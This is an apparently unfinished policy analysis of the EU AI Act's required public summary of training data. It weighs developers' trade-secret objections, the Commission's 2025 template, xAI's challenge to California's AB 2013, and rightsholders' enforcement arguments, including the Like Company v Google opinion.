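# Trade secret objections to the EU AI Act's training-data summary

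## What the AI Act requires and what the template asks for

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Developers argue that the summary must not expose their trade secrets. Rightsholders, the people and companies that own copyright or a related right, reply that they cannot enforce copyright against a developer without knowing what it copied.

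Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires a developer (the Act's term is "provider") that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The Act does not define "sufficiently detailed". The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the other documentation requirements in Article 53, but they must still publish the summary.

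Point (d) contains no exception for trade secrets, unlike point (b) of the same article, which obliges developers to give technical information to companies that build on their models, "without prejudice" to the protection of trade secrets. Paragraph 7 keeps trade secrets confidential once the authorities have obtained them, but this is little help with a document that the developer must publish. For the summary, the balance between disclosure and trade secret protection comes from Recital 107, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a regulation, but a recital cannot override an article.

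The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reprints the recital, which both sides can cite in support of their position. Under the recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take due account of trade secrets and confidential business information. It should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise and enforce their rights. For example, it could list the main data collections, "such as large private or public databases or data archives", and give a narrative explanation of the other sources.

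### Trade secrets and the copyright opt-out

Under Directive 2016/943, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions. It must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information can count as secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a developer's full list of scraped sites, or the weight it gave to each, may be secret even if anyone can read the sites themselves. The two sides dispute, among other things, whether such a list has commercial value because it is secret.

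The rightsholders' interest depends on the 2019 copyright directive, which covers text and data mining. This is the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of content, and developers use it to gather training data. Article 4 of the directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rightsholder has opted out, meaning they have "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, for instance by machine-readable means. One common form of opt-out is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Recital 105 of the AI Act confirms that after an opt-out the developer needs the rightsholder's permission to mine the work, though an opt-out does not stop mining for scientific research. Article 53(1)(c) of the Act separately requires developers to have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs.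 A rightsholder who has opted out will want to know whether a given developer found and respected the opt-out.

### How the Commission made the template

The AI Office held a public consultation from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received over 430 responses. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), a slide presentation of 17 January, compares the positions of developers with those of rightsholders and civil society groups. Developers opposed any disclosure of individual works or web addresses, their methods for processing data, or the precise percentage breakdown of the data. They also wanted a broad reading of "trade secret", and warned that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities and take away their competitive advantage. Rightsholders and civil society groups wanted developers to disclose, work by work, everything used to train and test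 a model, and argued that developers should not be able to withhold essential information as a trade secret. The officials themselves said that developers would disclose "the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

The same slides included a preliminary version of the template. The AI Office invited written comments by 31 January from the people then helping to draft the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for developers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission says the final version took account of comments from 111 stakeholders, including developers, rightsholder organisations, academics and public authorities. It adopted the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to use it took effect.

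### What a developer reports, source by source

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form. It covers general information, the sources of the data, and some aspects of how the developer processed the data. The template applies to every stage of training, from initial training on bulk data to final fine-tuning, and to all content, whether or not copyright protects it. It excludes documents that a finished model only retrieves while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

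In the explanatory notice that accompanies the template, the European Commission says it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law meaningfully. It meant to let developers keep private any commercially sensitive information about their data sources, as well as exactly how they select data and train on it.

For each type of data, such as text, images, audio or video, the developer reports how much it used by ticking one of three bands. The bands for text are less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom, so the developers of a small research model and a large commercial one can tick the same box. The bands for images divide at 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and for video at 10,000 and 1 million hours. The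 developer also describes the types of content in general terms (the form's examples include fiction, press publications and source code) and gives the languages and the month in which it last collected data.

The developer does not have to report how much of the total came from each source. The Commission says explicitly that it does not ask for "the exact mix and composition of data sources". It evidently meant to support this limit with case law from the EU's Court of Justice, but the footnote in the text of 24 July 2025 is still a drafting note, "Ref to ECJ case-law aligned with this approach", and names no case.

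**Public datasets.** The template asks for more detail on datasets that a third party has compiled and that anyone can download for free. The developer must name and link to each "large" one, and may describe the rest in general terms. A dataset is large if, in any one modality, it makes up more than 3% of all the data the developer used from public datasets. For example, if a developer used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold is 300 billion tokens, so it would have to name a dataset of 400 billion tokens but could describe one of 200 billion in general terms. At most 33 datasets can each exceed 3% of the same total, so a developer will never have to name more than 33 for text.

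A dataset's size is measured after filtering. In the example above, a developer that downloads a dataset of a trillion tokens and keeps 200 billion of them would not have to name it. Because the threshold is relative, even a tiny dataset can meet it. If all of a developer's public image data came from one small collection, that collection is 100% of the modality and the developer must name it. The Commission requires more detail about these datasets because their contents are already public.

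**Licensed data.** The developer answers yes or no on whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders or their representatives, and ticks the modalities the licences cover. It need not identify the licensors or the works, or report the amount. The Commission justifies this by saying that the rightsholders are parties to the licences, so they do not need a public notice.

**Other private datasets.** A developer can also get closed datasets from data brokers or database owners without a commercial licence from the rightsholders. It must name the main ones only if they are publicly known or it wants to make them publicly known. Otherwise it describes them in general terms, giving their modality, their languages and whether they contain, for example, personal data or copyrighted works. This requirement is narrower than the example in Recital 107, which lists large private databases alongside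 public ones. The Commission presents the difference as one of its measures to protect trade secrets and gives no separate reason for it.

**The developer's own crawling.** A developer that scraped content from the web, or had someone scrape it on its behalf, must name its crawlers, the programs that visit and copy web pages. It must state their purposes and the period of collection, and describe how they behave, including how they treat paywalls and robots.txt. It must also describe the kinds of website and content they collected, and publish the domain list, which names the top 10% of all internet domains it scraped and used, ranked by the amount of content it took from each.

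A developer that scraped 2 million domains names 10% of them, or 200,000. Small and medium-sized companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A small company that scraped the same 2 million domains names 1,000, because 5% would be 100,000. The 1,000-domain cap applies only above 20,000 domains, so a small company that scraped 10,000 names 500.

Each entry names only a domain, such as "example.com", not individual pages, and the developer need not report how much it took from each domain. Open Future (2024), a European digital policy think tank, had proposed a weighted list of the top 5 percent or 100,000 domains. That would have given outsiders some idea of the proportions, the kind of information developers most wanted to keep secret.

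The Commission justifies the domain list as a way to help rightsholders and others exercise their rights. It did not require a list of individual works because, in its view, that would go beyond a "summary". It recommends that developers voluntarily answer, in good faith, when a rightsholder asks whether they scraped and used content from a domain that is not on the list.

The domain list leaves out all data that the developer got from someone else's public dataset. The main case is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit compiles and many developers use, which the template treats as a public dataset. Suppose two developers train on the same pages from the same 2 million domains. The first collected the pages with its own crawler and lists 200,000 domains. The second downloaded them from Common Crawl, so it lists no domains and instead names and links to Common Crawl and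 describes in general terms how it chose the parts it used.

**User data.** The template asks two yes-or-no questions: whether the developer trained on people's exchanges with its AI models, and whether it trained on data from its other products, such as an email service or a social network. If so, the developer describes those products and ticks the modalities of the data, such as text or images. It does not have to disclose the amount. The Commission calls this "minimal information" and gives no specific reason for not asking for more, though it notes on its questions-and-answers page that the template requires no disclosure of personal information and refers readers to developers' privacy statements for more.

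Synthetic data is material that one AI model generated and the developer used to train another. The developer must name any general-purpose AI model on the market that it used for this, and link to that model's summary if there is one. If it used an unreleased model, perhaps one of its own, it must provide information about that model, including a general description of the training data, as far as the developer knows it and rightsholders may need it. The Commission wanted to prevent circumvention. Without this rule, a developer could train a private model on works it did not want to disclose, train the commercial model on the private model's output, and report only that output.

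Anything else goes into a narrative description. Books that the developer scanned itself belong here, as do datasets that it paid people to label.

In the template's section on data processing, the developer reports whether it has signed the Code of Practice, which includes commitments to respect opt-outs. It also describes the measures it took before training to respect them, including the technical protocols it honours. The Commission included this information because rightsholders need it to exercise their rights. The developer must also describe, in general terms, how it avoided or removed illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, but the template expressly exempts details of internal business practices and trade secrets from that description. The template also doesn't cover data selection meant to make the model more capable, which is a large part of the "secret recipe".

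### What changed between January and July 2025

*Just in time! EU AI Office publishes template*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the final template as largely following the structure of the January version. The Commission did keep that structure, but it changed a good deal of the content.

| Item | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | A figure for each modality, overall and again for most sources | One of three bands for each modality, overall only |
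| Public datasets to name | Above 5% of the data in the category | Above 3% of the category in any one modality |
| Licensed data | Size for each modality | Yes or no, and the modality |
| Other private datasets | List of those above 5%, with identifiers and any available links | Names only if publicly known |
| Domain list | Top 10% for each modality | One top 10%, representative across modalities |
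| Shorter domain list for small companies | Not for models with systemic risk | For all small companies |
| Opt-outs | Measures during collection and after it | Measures before and during collection |
| Content removed | Whatever the developer considered unwanted | Content illegal under EU law |

(Models with systemic risk are the most advanced general-purpose models, on which the Act places extra duties.)

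The removal of the size figures probably matters most. Under the January version, a developer might have reported 6 trillion tokens of scraped text, 3 trillion from public datasets and 1 trillion under licence. A competitor could then have calculated a mix of 60, 30 and 10 percent. Developers had objected to disclosing this kind of percentage, and the final template gives no way to calculate it.

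On public datasets, the Commission moved towards the critics of the January version. *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), which the think tank Open Future wrote with the Mozilla Foundation, objected that a single 5% threshold would leave text underreported because video and images are bulkier. It also warned that a developer could split Common Crawl by language or country domain until every piece fell below the threshold. The final template has a lower threshold, counts each modality separately and forbids splitting. The Commission did not grant Open Future's main request, a complete list of datasets.

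Slaughter and May reported that, in early reactions to the template, some developers still feared for their trade secrets, while many rightsholders thought it had too little detail to help them enforce their rights.

### Dates and fines

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A developer must publish the summary on its own website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the day it places a new model on the EU market. If it continues training the model on data that the summary does not reflect, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become the developer of the result reports only the data it used for the modification.

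Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. They may leave out information that they cannot recover despite their best efforts, or that would take disproportionate effort to recover, but they must state and justify any gaps.

The Commission could not enforce these requirements during the first year, until 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first formal requests went to developers on 24 August. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and may demand corrections. Under Recital 108, it does not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance, which remains a matter for rightsholders and the courts.

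If the Commission finds that a developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. In July 2026 the EU amended many other parts of the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the maximum fine or the 2027 deadline.

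## The developers' argument from trade secrets

Developers put their case to the Commission directly and through trade associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include some of the leading AI developers, wrote in a position paper that developers' trade secrets "need to be safeguarded at all costs" (quoted in Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act*, 2024). It called the exact content used to train a model "very sensitive information that requires strict protection".

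In January 2025, the association published a rival template, three days before the AI Office presented its preliminary version. According to CCIA's *AI Transparency* (2025), the template's first principle is that disclosure "may not compromise AI model safety, trade secrets, or confidential business information". Developers using the template would state the types of data, such as podcasts and books, and the main kinds of source, such as open-access archives and scraped public websites. They would also explain how they selected the data and used it in training. The announcement does not mention a list of domains.

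The European AI Office reported that, in its consultation, developers also opposed disclosing algorithms, model architecture and legal advice. The final template requires none of these, but Slaughter and May reported that some developers still feared for their trade secrets.

A much more detailed version of the argument comes from the United States, in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The company, which develops the Grok models, was asking a federal court to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Applied to the EU summary, the argument has four premises:

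1. A developer's choice, filtering and mixture of data give it a competitive advantage.
2. This information is secret.
3. A public summary would hand it to competitors.
4. The AI Act requires the Commission to prevent that.

Developers claim trade secret protection for two kinds of information, and their argument is much stronger for one than for the other. The first is the identity of their data sources. The second is how they filter the data, how much weight they give each source, and the order in which they train the model on them.

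### Whether the data give a competitive advantage

xAI argues that a model is only as good as its data, so developers look for sources that their competitors are not using. Its example is legal data. Many developers might train on the websites of federal and state courts, but one that also uses less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia, may end up with a better legal model. The company says that the amount of data is valuable information too, and so are its cleaning methods, because they show which data it believes most improve the model.

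It is hard to dispute that developers keep the composition of their training data secret partly for competitive reasons, and even their critics accept this. Open Future notes that OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but not that of GPT-4, and says that leading companies gave up transparency to gain a competitive advantage.

The think tank Open Future disputes that developers' data sources are trade secrets. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller, calls it an "open secret" that the large developers all train on essentially the same public data, namely everything they can get. If so, their domain lists would be nearly identical and would reveal no meaningful trade secret.

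Warso and Keller do not compare actual datasets, and the best test of their claim of convergence would be the lists that developers had not yet published. xAI conceded part of the claim in its complaint, acknowledging that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", but argued that the differences are what matter. Both positions could be right, because the claim is about the public data used in the first, largest stage of training. It does not extend to licensed archives or to the smaller, higher-quality datasets that developers put together for fine-tuning, where an unusual source is probably worth most.

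Open Future's two articles are also in tension. In 2024, Open Future argued that information about sources would help start-ups and other challengers find and license high-quality data. This would increase competition by helping developers' competitors, which is what developers object to. The two positions are consistent only if the large developers already know each other's sources and the newcomers do not.

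### Whether the information is secret

Developers try to keep their training data secret. At xAI, employees sign confidentiality provisions and can open only the datasets they need, and only while a project lasts. The company also runs simulated security breaches. Open Future accepts that developers take such steps, but says a developer should have to show, for each category of information, that it is actually secret and has commercial value because it is secret. In its view, data from public websites and from repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face arguably cannot be secret. Filtering tools that anyone can download probably cannot be secret either.

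The developers reply that the secret is the combination, which EU law can protect even when each component is public. xAI cites similar American case law, under which a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

This reply works well for the recipe but less well for a list of the largest scraped domains. That list is probably the easiest part of the combination to guess, because a competitor with its own crawler already knows which websites are large. If Warso and Keller are right, people in the industry already know most of the list.

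Open Future's second objection is that a summary of secret data is not the data itself, and nobody could reconstruct the data from it. This is a fair answer to CCIA, whose position paper objected to "sharing the exact content", which the template does not require. But it does not answer xAI, because a competitor that learns the name of a valuable source can collect or license the data from that source without reconstructing anything.

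### What a competitor could learn from the summary

xAI says that if it revealed details of its datasets, competitors would "immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing". A summary under the EU template could lead to this only if it named a source that a competitor lacks and can get.

Licensed archives and private datasets are the sources most likely to fit that description. The template lets developers withhold nearly all of those names, though four other fields reveal more.

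A competitor could compare the domain list with its own crawl and find domains it had missed. If a large website was not on the list, the competitor could infer that the developer had filtered it out, respected an opt-out or got the content another way, but it could not tell which. Each new version of a summary must link to the previous ones, so the competitor could also see which domains had been added. It would not learn how heavily the developer weighted each domain. The list names only the top 10% of domains by volume, so it may well leave out a small specialist website of the kind that xAI describes. But a large developer's list could be long enough to include many obscure domains.

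Because the 3% threshold applies after filtering, naming a large public dataset reveals that the developer kept a substantial amount of it, which gives a very rough clue to the training data mixture.

A developer that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its "general approach" to choosing that part. This rule comes closest to requiring disclosure of the filtering method, but a general answer is enough to comply.

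Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, is both a training technique and a source of synthetic data, so a developer that has to name the other model reveals part of how it trained its own. The European Commission considers this disclosure beneficial because it may make markets more transparent and competitive and help companies understand how others have used their models.

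So a summary would give competitors some information, mostly about sources, and little about how developers select and use data, which the Commission mostly left out. CCIA's template would instead have developers explain how they select and use data, but describe sources by type.

### What the law requires of the Commission

Four legal texts bear on the last premise.

| Text | What it provides |
|---|---|
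| Article 53(1)(b), AI Act | Developers must inform companies that build on their models, "without prejudice" to the protection of trade secrets |
| Article 53(1)(d), AI Act | Developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary"; no mention of trade secrets |
| Recital 107, AI Act | The summary should take "into due account the need to protect trade secrets" |
| Article 1(2)(b), Directive 2016/943 | The directive does not affect laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to the public for reasons of public interest |

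The difference between points (b) and (d) favours the rightsholders, because it suggests that the legislators did not want a trade secrets proviso in point (d). Developers can reasonably answer that point (d) requires only a summary and that Recital 107 guides its interpretation. But a developer that relies on the recital must also accept the rest of it, including the aim of helping copyright holders enforce their rights and the suggestion that developers list their main data collections.

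Open Future argues against CCIA's phrase "at all costs" that taking "due account" of something means weighing it, and the wording supports this reading. Open Future also cites Recital 21 of the trade secrets directive, under which the protection of trade secrets should not undermine fundamental rights or the public interest. This is weaker support, because the recital is about the remedies courts order against people who misuse a trade secret.

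Article 1(2)(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive matters more because it prevents a developer from using the directive to resist a duty of disclosure that the EU has imposed in the public interest. The developer would instead have to argue that the template goes beyond what Article 53(1)(d) allows, or that it breaches the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That argument might well have succeeded if the Commission had demanded full details of the training data, but it looks weak against the much more limited template the Commission adopted. The Act requires the Commission to consider trade secrets, which it did, but not to prevent every disclosure that a competitor might find useful.

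### Fear of copyright suits

Developers may be more worried about rightsholders than about competitors. A list of domains is useful evidence for a publisher that suspects a developer of copying its website. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), written when the template came out, predicts that rightsholders will "interrogate these summaries" with a view to suing. The risk of being sued is real. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that in November 2026 two publishers and a group of authors brought three suits against the companies behind Grok, alleging that the companies had pirated books for training.

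The industry's objections offer some evidence that developers are concerned about lawsuits as well as competitors. A competitor would gain most from knowing how a developer selects its data, while a rightsholder would gain most from knowing the names of the sources. CCIA was willing to describe selection, at least in general terms, but its form describes sources only by kind. Developers also told the AI Office that they did not want to disclose legal advice, which has more to do with lawsuits than with building a better model.

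Fear of lawsuits does not explain all of the objections. Developers also objected to publishing percentages, and xAI objects to revealing the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods, none of which would help a copyright claimant much. Open Future suggests that developers were also stalling until enforcement began in August 2026 and did not want to admit how similar their data are. Developers may have had all of these motives, and there is no direct evidence of which mattered most.

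A developer's motive for secrecy does not settle whether the information is a trade secret, but it could affect how much protection the secret deserves. Recital 14 of the trade secrets directive treats harm to a company's financial interests as a sign of commercial value, and a developer might argue that such harm includes the cost of being sued. But if a list is valuable mainly because it hides possible infringement, that is a poor reason to withhold it under a disclosure rule meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

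### The California case

xAI's suit against Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has tested a similar argument in court. AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. It requires a "high-level summary" that addresses 12 topics, some of which go further than the EU template.

| Item | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Number of data points, with ranges or estimates for changing datasets | One of three bands for each modality |
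| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Large public datasets and the domain list |
| Bought or licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed any | Whether it has licences, and for which modalities |
| Cleaning and processing | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | Measures on opt-outs and illegal content |
| Purpose | How the datasets serve the purpose of the system | Purposes of the crawlers only |

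xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a short disclosure the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It made three claims under the US Constitution. The first was that the law takes its property, in the form of trade secrets, without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also claimed that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that terms such as "dataset" are unconstitutionally vague. The law firm Goodwin notes how broad the claim to secrecy was: xAI said that having to name its sources in any more detail than "the Internet writ large" would appropriate its trade secrets.

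On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found that xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, as its property claim required. xAI had explained why unusual datasets would be valuable, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, that they were meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". He did accept that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) point out in *Trade Secrets 2026*.

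xAI came closer on free speech. The judge thought that the law probably regulates commercial speech, meaning information that helps people decide whether to buy or use a product, and US courts allow states more room to regulate this than other speech. In his view, it strained credulity to argue that no consumer could make use of information about training data. But he found the evidence too thin to say whether the law demands more than it needs to, and gave xAI a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, which is less than the likelihood it had to show. He also found it too early to call the law vague, and observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

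xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California replied that the required disclosures are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). Several outside groups filed briefs supporting the law. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026), Whitmer and Rashkovich, two of the lawyers involved, compare the summary to an ingredient label and warn that a win for xAI would give companies a way to attack every state law on AI transparency.

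The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. In its last brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer what limits the state's power to demand information. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. The lower court has paused the rest of the case, and developers must publish their summaries in the meantime.

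None of this binds a European court, and most of it rests on constitutional rules that the EU does not share. The EU's Charter protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, but it allows proportionate limits on both. A European judge would therefore ask whether the template requires more than its purpose justifies. The First Amendment question, on which xAI has done best, has no close counterpart in the dispute over the summary.

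The part about trade secrets is more relevant because the American definitions are very similar to the European one. Open Future had already argued that developers should substantiate their claims category by category. When a developer had the chance to do this in court, it described the industry in general rather than its own data. This may have been a pleading strategy, since a company has good reason not to describe its secrets in a public complaint.

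The required disclosures also differ. xAI's objections to disclosing its cleaning methods and the size of its datasets hardly apply to the EU template. Its objection to naming sources is stronger against the template than against AB 2013, because only the template expressly requires a list of domains. A ruling for xAI on free speech would therefore be of little use to developers in Europe. A later finding that the names of particular sources are trade secrets would help them more, but they would still have to show that protecting those secrets outweighs the rightsholders' interest in seeing the list.

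## The rightsholders' argument from enforcement

Six days after the Commission adopted the template, 40 organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected it in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). The signatories include IFPI, which represents the recording industry, and federations of writers, journalists, newspaper publishers and picture agencies. They said the template would not provide "sufficient" transparency about most of the works developers use, and asked the Commission to revisit it.

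The signatories did not identify any field of the template that asks for too little, and they did not mention trade secrets. Rightsholders have since explained their reasoning more clearly to the Commission. A rightsholder who does not know that a developer used a work cannot sue over it, negotiate a licence for it or check whether the developer respected an opt-out. Enforcing copyright is one of the summary's stated purposes under the Act. They argue that lists of datasets and domains are too coarse for that purpose, so the summary should give more detail, ideally a list of individual works, even where developers claim trade secrecy.

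Rightsholders are correct about the Act's purpose, but the coalition quoted Recital 107 selectively, leaving out the part about trade secrets. The rest of the argument is more open to dispute.

### How far rightsholders depend on disclosure

Some rightsholders already license their work without a public summary. Paul Keller's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (Open Future, 2026) analyses 432 responses to a Commission call for evidence on copyright and counts 125 that favour direct licensing, typically from large rightsholders who cite their existing deals with developers as proof that the market works. Keller used a language model to classify the responses and treats the counts as orders of magnitude. A big publisher can therefore sell access to its archive without a full account of past training. A single novelist has much less bargaining power, and nobody can claim payment for past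 training without knowing that it took place.

A rightsholder who suspects a developer can also prompt its model to see whether it reproduces the work. This is a poor test, because a model can learn from a book without repeating a passage. The test may also become less informative, since developers that sign the Code of Practice commit to reducing the risk of infringing output. Website owners can search their server logs for known crawlers, but the logs will not show who later downloaded the pages from an archive such as Common Crawl.

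Rightsholders overstate their case when they say they can do nothing without disclosure. The claim is closest to true for past use and for those who do not run their own websites.

### What a newspaper, a novelist and a photographer would learn

Suppose a developer scraped 2 million domains with its own crawler and filled in the template correctly, so its domain list has 200,000 entries.

A large newspaper's domain is probably on the summary's list of domains. The newspaper then learns that the developer scraped and used some of its content, but not which articles or how many. It also learns which crawlers the developer ran, over what period, and how the developer says it handled opt-outs. If the developer collected data from January to December 2025 and the newspaper had opted out in 2024, the newspaper has good evidence that the developer ignored the opt-out. If it opted out in June 2025,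 it cannot tell whether the developer copied its articles before or after that. And if the developer got the articles from Common Crawl, the newspaper's domain need not appear on the list.

A novelist whose book is in a small dataset learns much less. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, so a collection of 50,000 novels has about 6.5 billion tokens. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens from public datasets has to name only those above 300 billion tokens, or about 2.3 million novels. It can describe the smaller collection in general terms, and the novelist may learn only that the training data included fiction. A developer that used 200 billion tokens from public datasets has a threshold of 6 billion, so it would have to name the collection, and the novelist could then look for the book in it. But if the collection is private, the developer can usually withhold its name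 whatever its size.

The photographer's pictures appear on other people's sites, such as newspapers, shops and blogs. Many of those domains may be on the list, but the list covers all modalities together, so it does not show that the developer took the pictures. The developer may have scraped a given site only for its text. Checking the opt-out is also harder because the website's owner, not the photographer, controls its robots.txt file. CEPIC (2026), which represents picture agencies, has asked the Commission for more effective opt-outs for visual works.

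The complaint that the template is too coarse is therefore strong for novelists and photographers but weaker for newspapers, which get enough information to confront the developer, though not enough to prove a claim for any particular article.

A contributor to Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* called Open Future and Mozilla's 2024 blueprint for the summary one of the most comprehensive proposals at the time and said it addressed the necessary trade-offs. The blueprint's weighted domain list would have let the newspaper estimate its share of the data, though in the example above the list would have had only 100,000 entries. The complete list of datasets that the two organisations later requested would have helped the novelist most. Neither list would have been much help to the photographer, who needs to find individual pictures.

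### A summary or a list of works

The Commission answers that a list of every work would not be a "summary", which is the more natural reading of the Act. Rightsholders can reply that the Act does not rule out a list of the protected content used for training. The French government's advisory council on copyright, CSPLA (2024), argued this before the Commission settled the template. But even if the Act permits such a list, it does not require one, and it leaves the template to the AI Office.

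The AI Office does not check training data work by work, but the Commission can act on complaints, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The lack of routine checks helps the rightsholders' case in one respect, because only they will look for individual works, and they need disclosed information to search.

The European Commission has partly accepted that point. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) says that the duty aims to let rightsholders "assess the use of their content". It then makes a narrower claim for the template, which will help them assess the "data modalities and type of content" that a developer used. A novelist who learns that a developer used fiction still doesn't know whether it used a particular novel. The Commission says it will explore "complementary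 mechanisms" to give rightsholders the information they need for licensing and enforcement.

The Commission was replying to a European Parliament resolution that largely took the rightsholders' side. The resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls for an "itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". Parliament adopted it on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, but it does not bind the Commission.

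The resolution also states that merely identifying the third-party content a developer used "does not constitute trade secrets under EU law". It gives no reasons, and the claim is doubtful as a general rule. The trade secrets directive has no exception for training data, and the identity of an unusual source could meet all three of its conditions for protection. Parliament did not need the claim, because EU law can put the public interest in disclosure above trade secret protection.

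An itemised list would also be hard to produce. Copyright arises without registration, as the resolution notes, so a developer has no complete register to check billions of files against. The developer might have to publish a list of web addresses instead. The newspaper could search that list for its own articles, but the photographer would still have to know every page where someone had posted one of their pictures.

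### The problem of proof in Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice shows how hard it can be to prove that a developer trained on particular content. Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. It alleged that Google had trained the underlying models on its articles and that Gemini had reproduced the articles in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice how EU law applies to the training and the reproduction.

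On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considered them hypothetical for two reasons. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. And training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers. (Like Company relies on that right and not on copyright.)

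In the company's example, described in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), a user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's answer gave the dimensions of a pool that the article did not mention. Even an accurate summary would have proved little about training, because Gemini can retrieve web pages while it answers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) accepts that Gemini "presumably" used the articles to answer questions, but finds that "nothing supports the assumption" that Google trained on them.

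A public summary might have supplied some of the missing evidence, but Google does not have to publish one for models this old until August 2027. If a summary had listed the company's domain, it would have resolved only the first objection. The training questions would still have failed on the second, which is unrelated to disclosure.

Szpunar added, for completeness, that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. If the Court agrees, a rightsholder will have to prove both that a developer used its work and that the exception does not apply, for example because the rightsholder had opted out or the developer lacked lawful access to the work. A photographer who discovers that a developer used 500 of their pictures from websites with no opt-out might therefore have no claim.

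Keller similarly argues that work-level transparency, which he supports, does not resolve the conflict over who must authorise training and who gets paid. In his view, licensing will work only for rightsholders large enough to negotiate, and only with developers that choose to take part. Open Future promotes its own alternative, a levy on the commercial use of AI models, but the objection does not depend on that proposal. Disclosure helps rightsholders enforce the rights they have, but the opinion suggests that these may be narrower than they hope.

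The Court has not yet ruled, and the opinion does not bind it. On 23 November, *Beyond AI News Summaries* (Fernández Carballo, 2026) still treated the opinion as the latest development. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) reports that two more Hungarian cases on generative AI and copyright are pending.

### Other routes to evidence

The case for overriding trade secrecy with a more detailed public summary is weaker if rightsholders can get the evidence they need in another way, such as through confidential disclosure.

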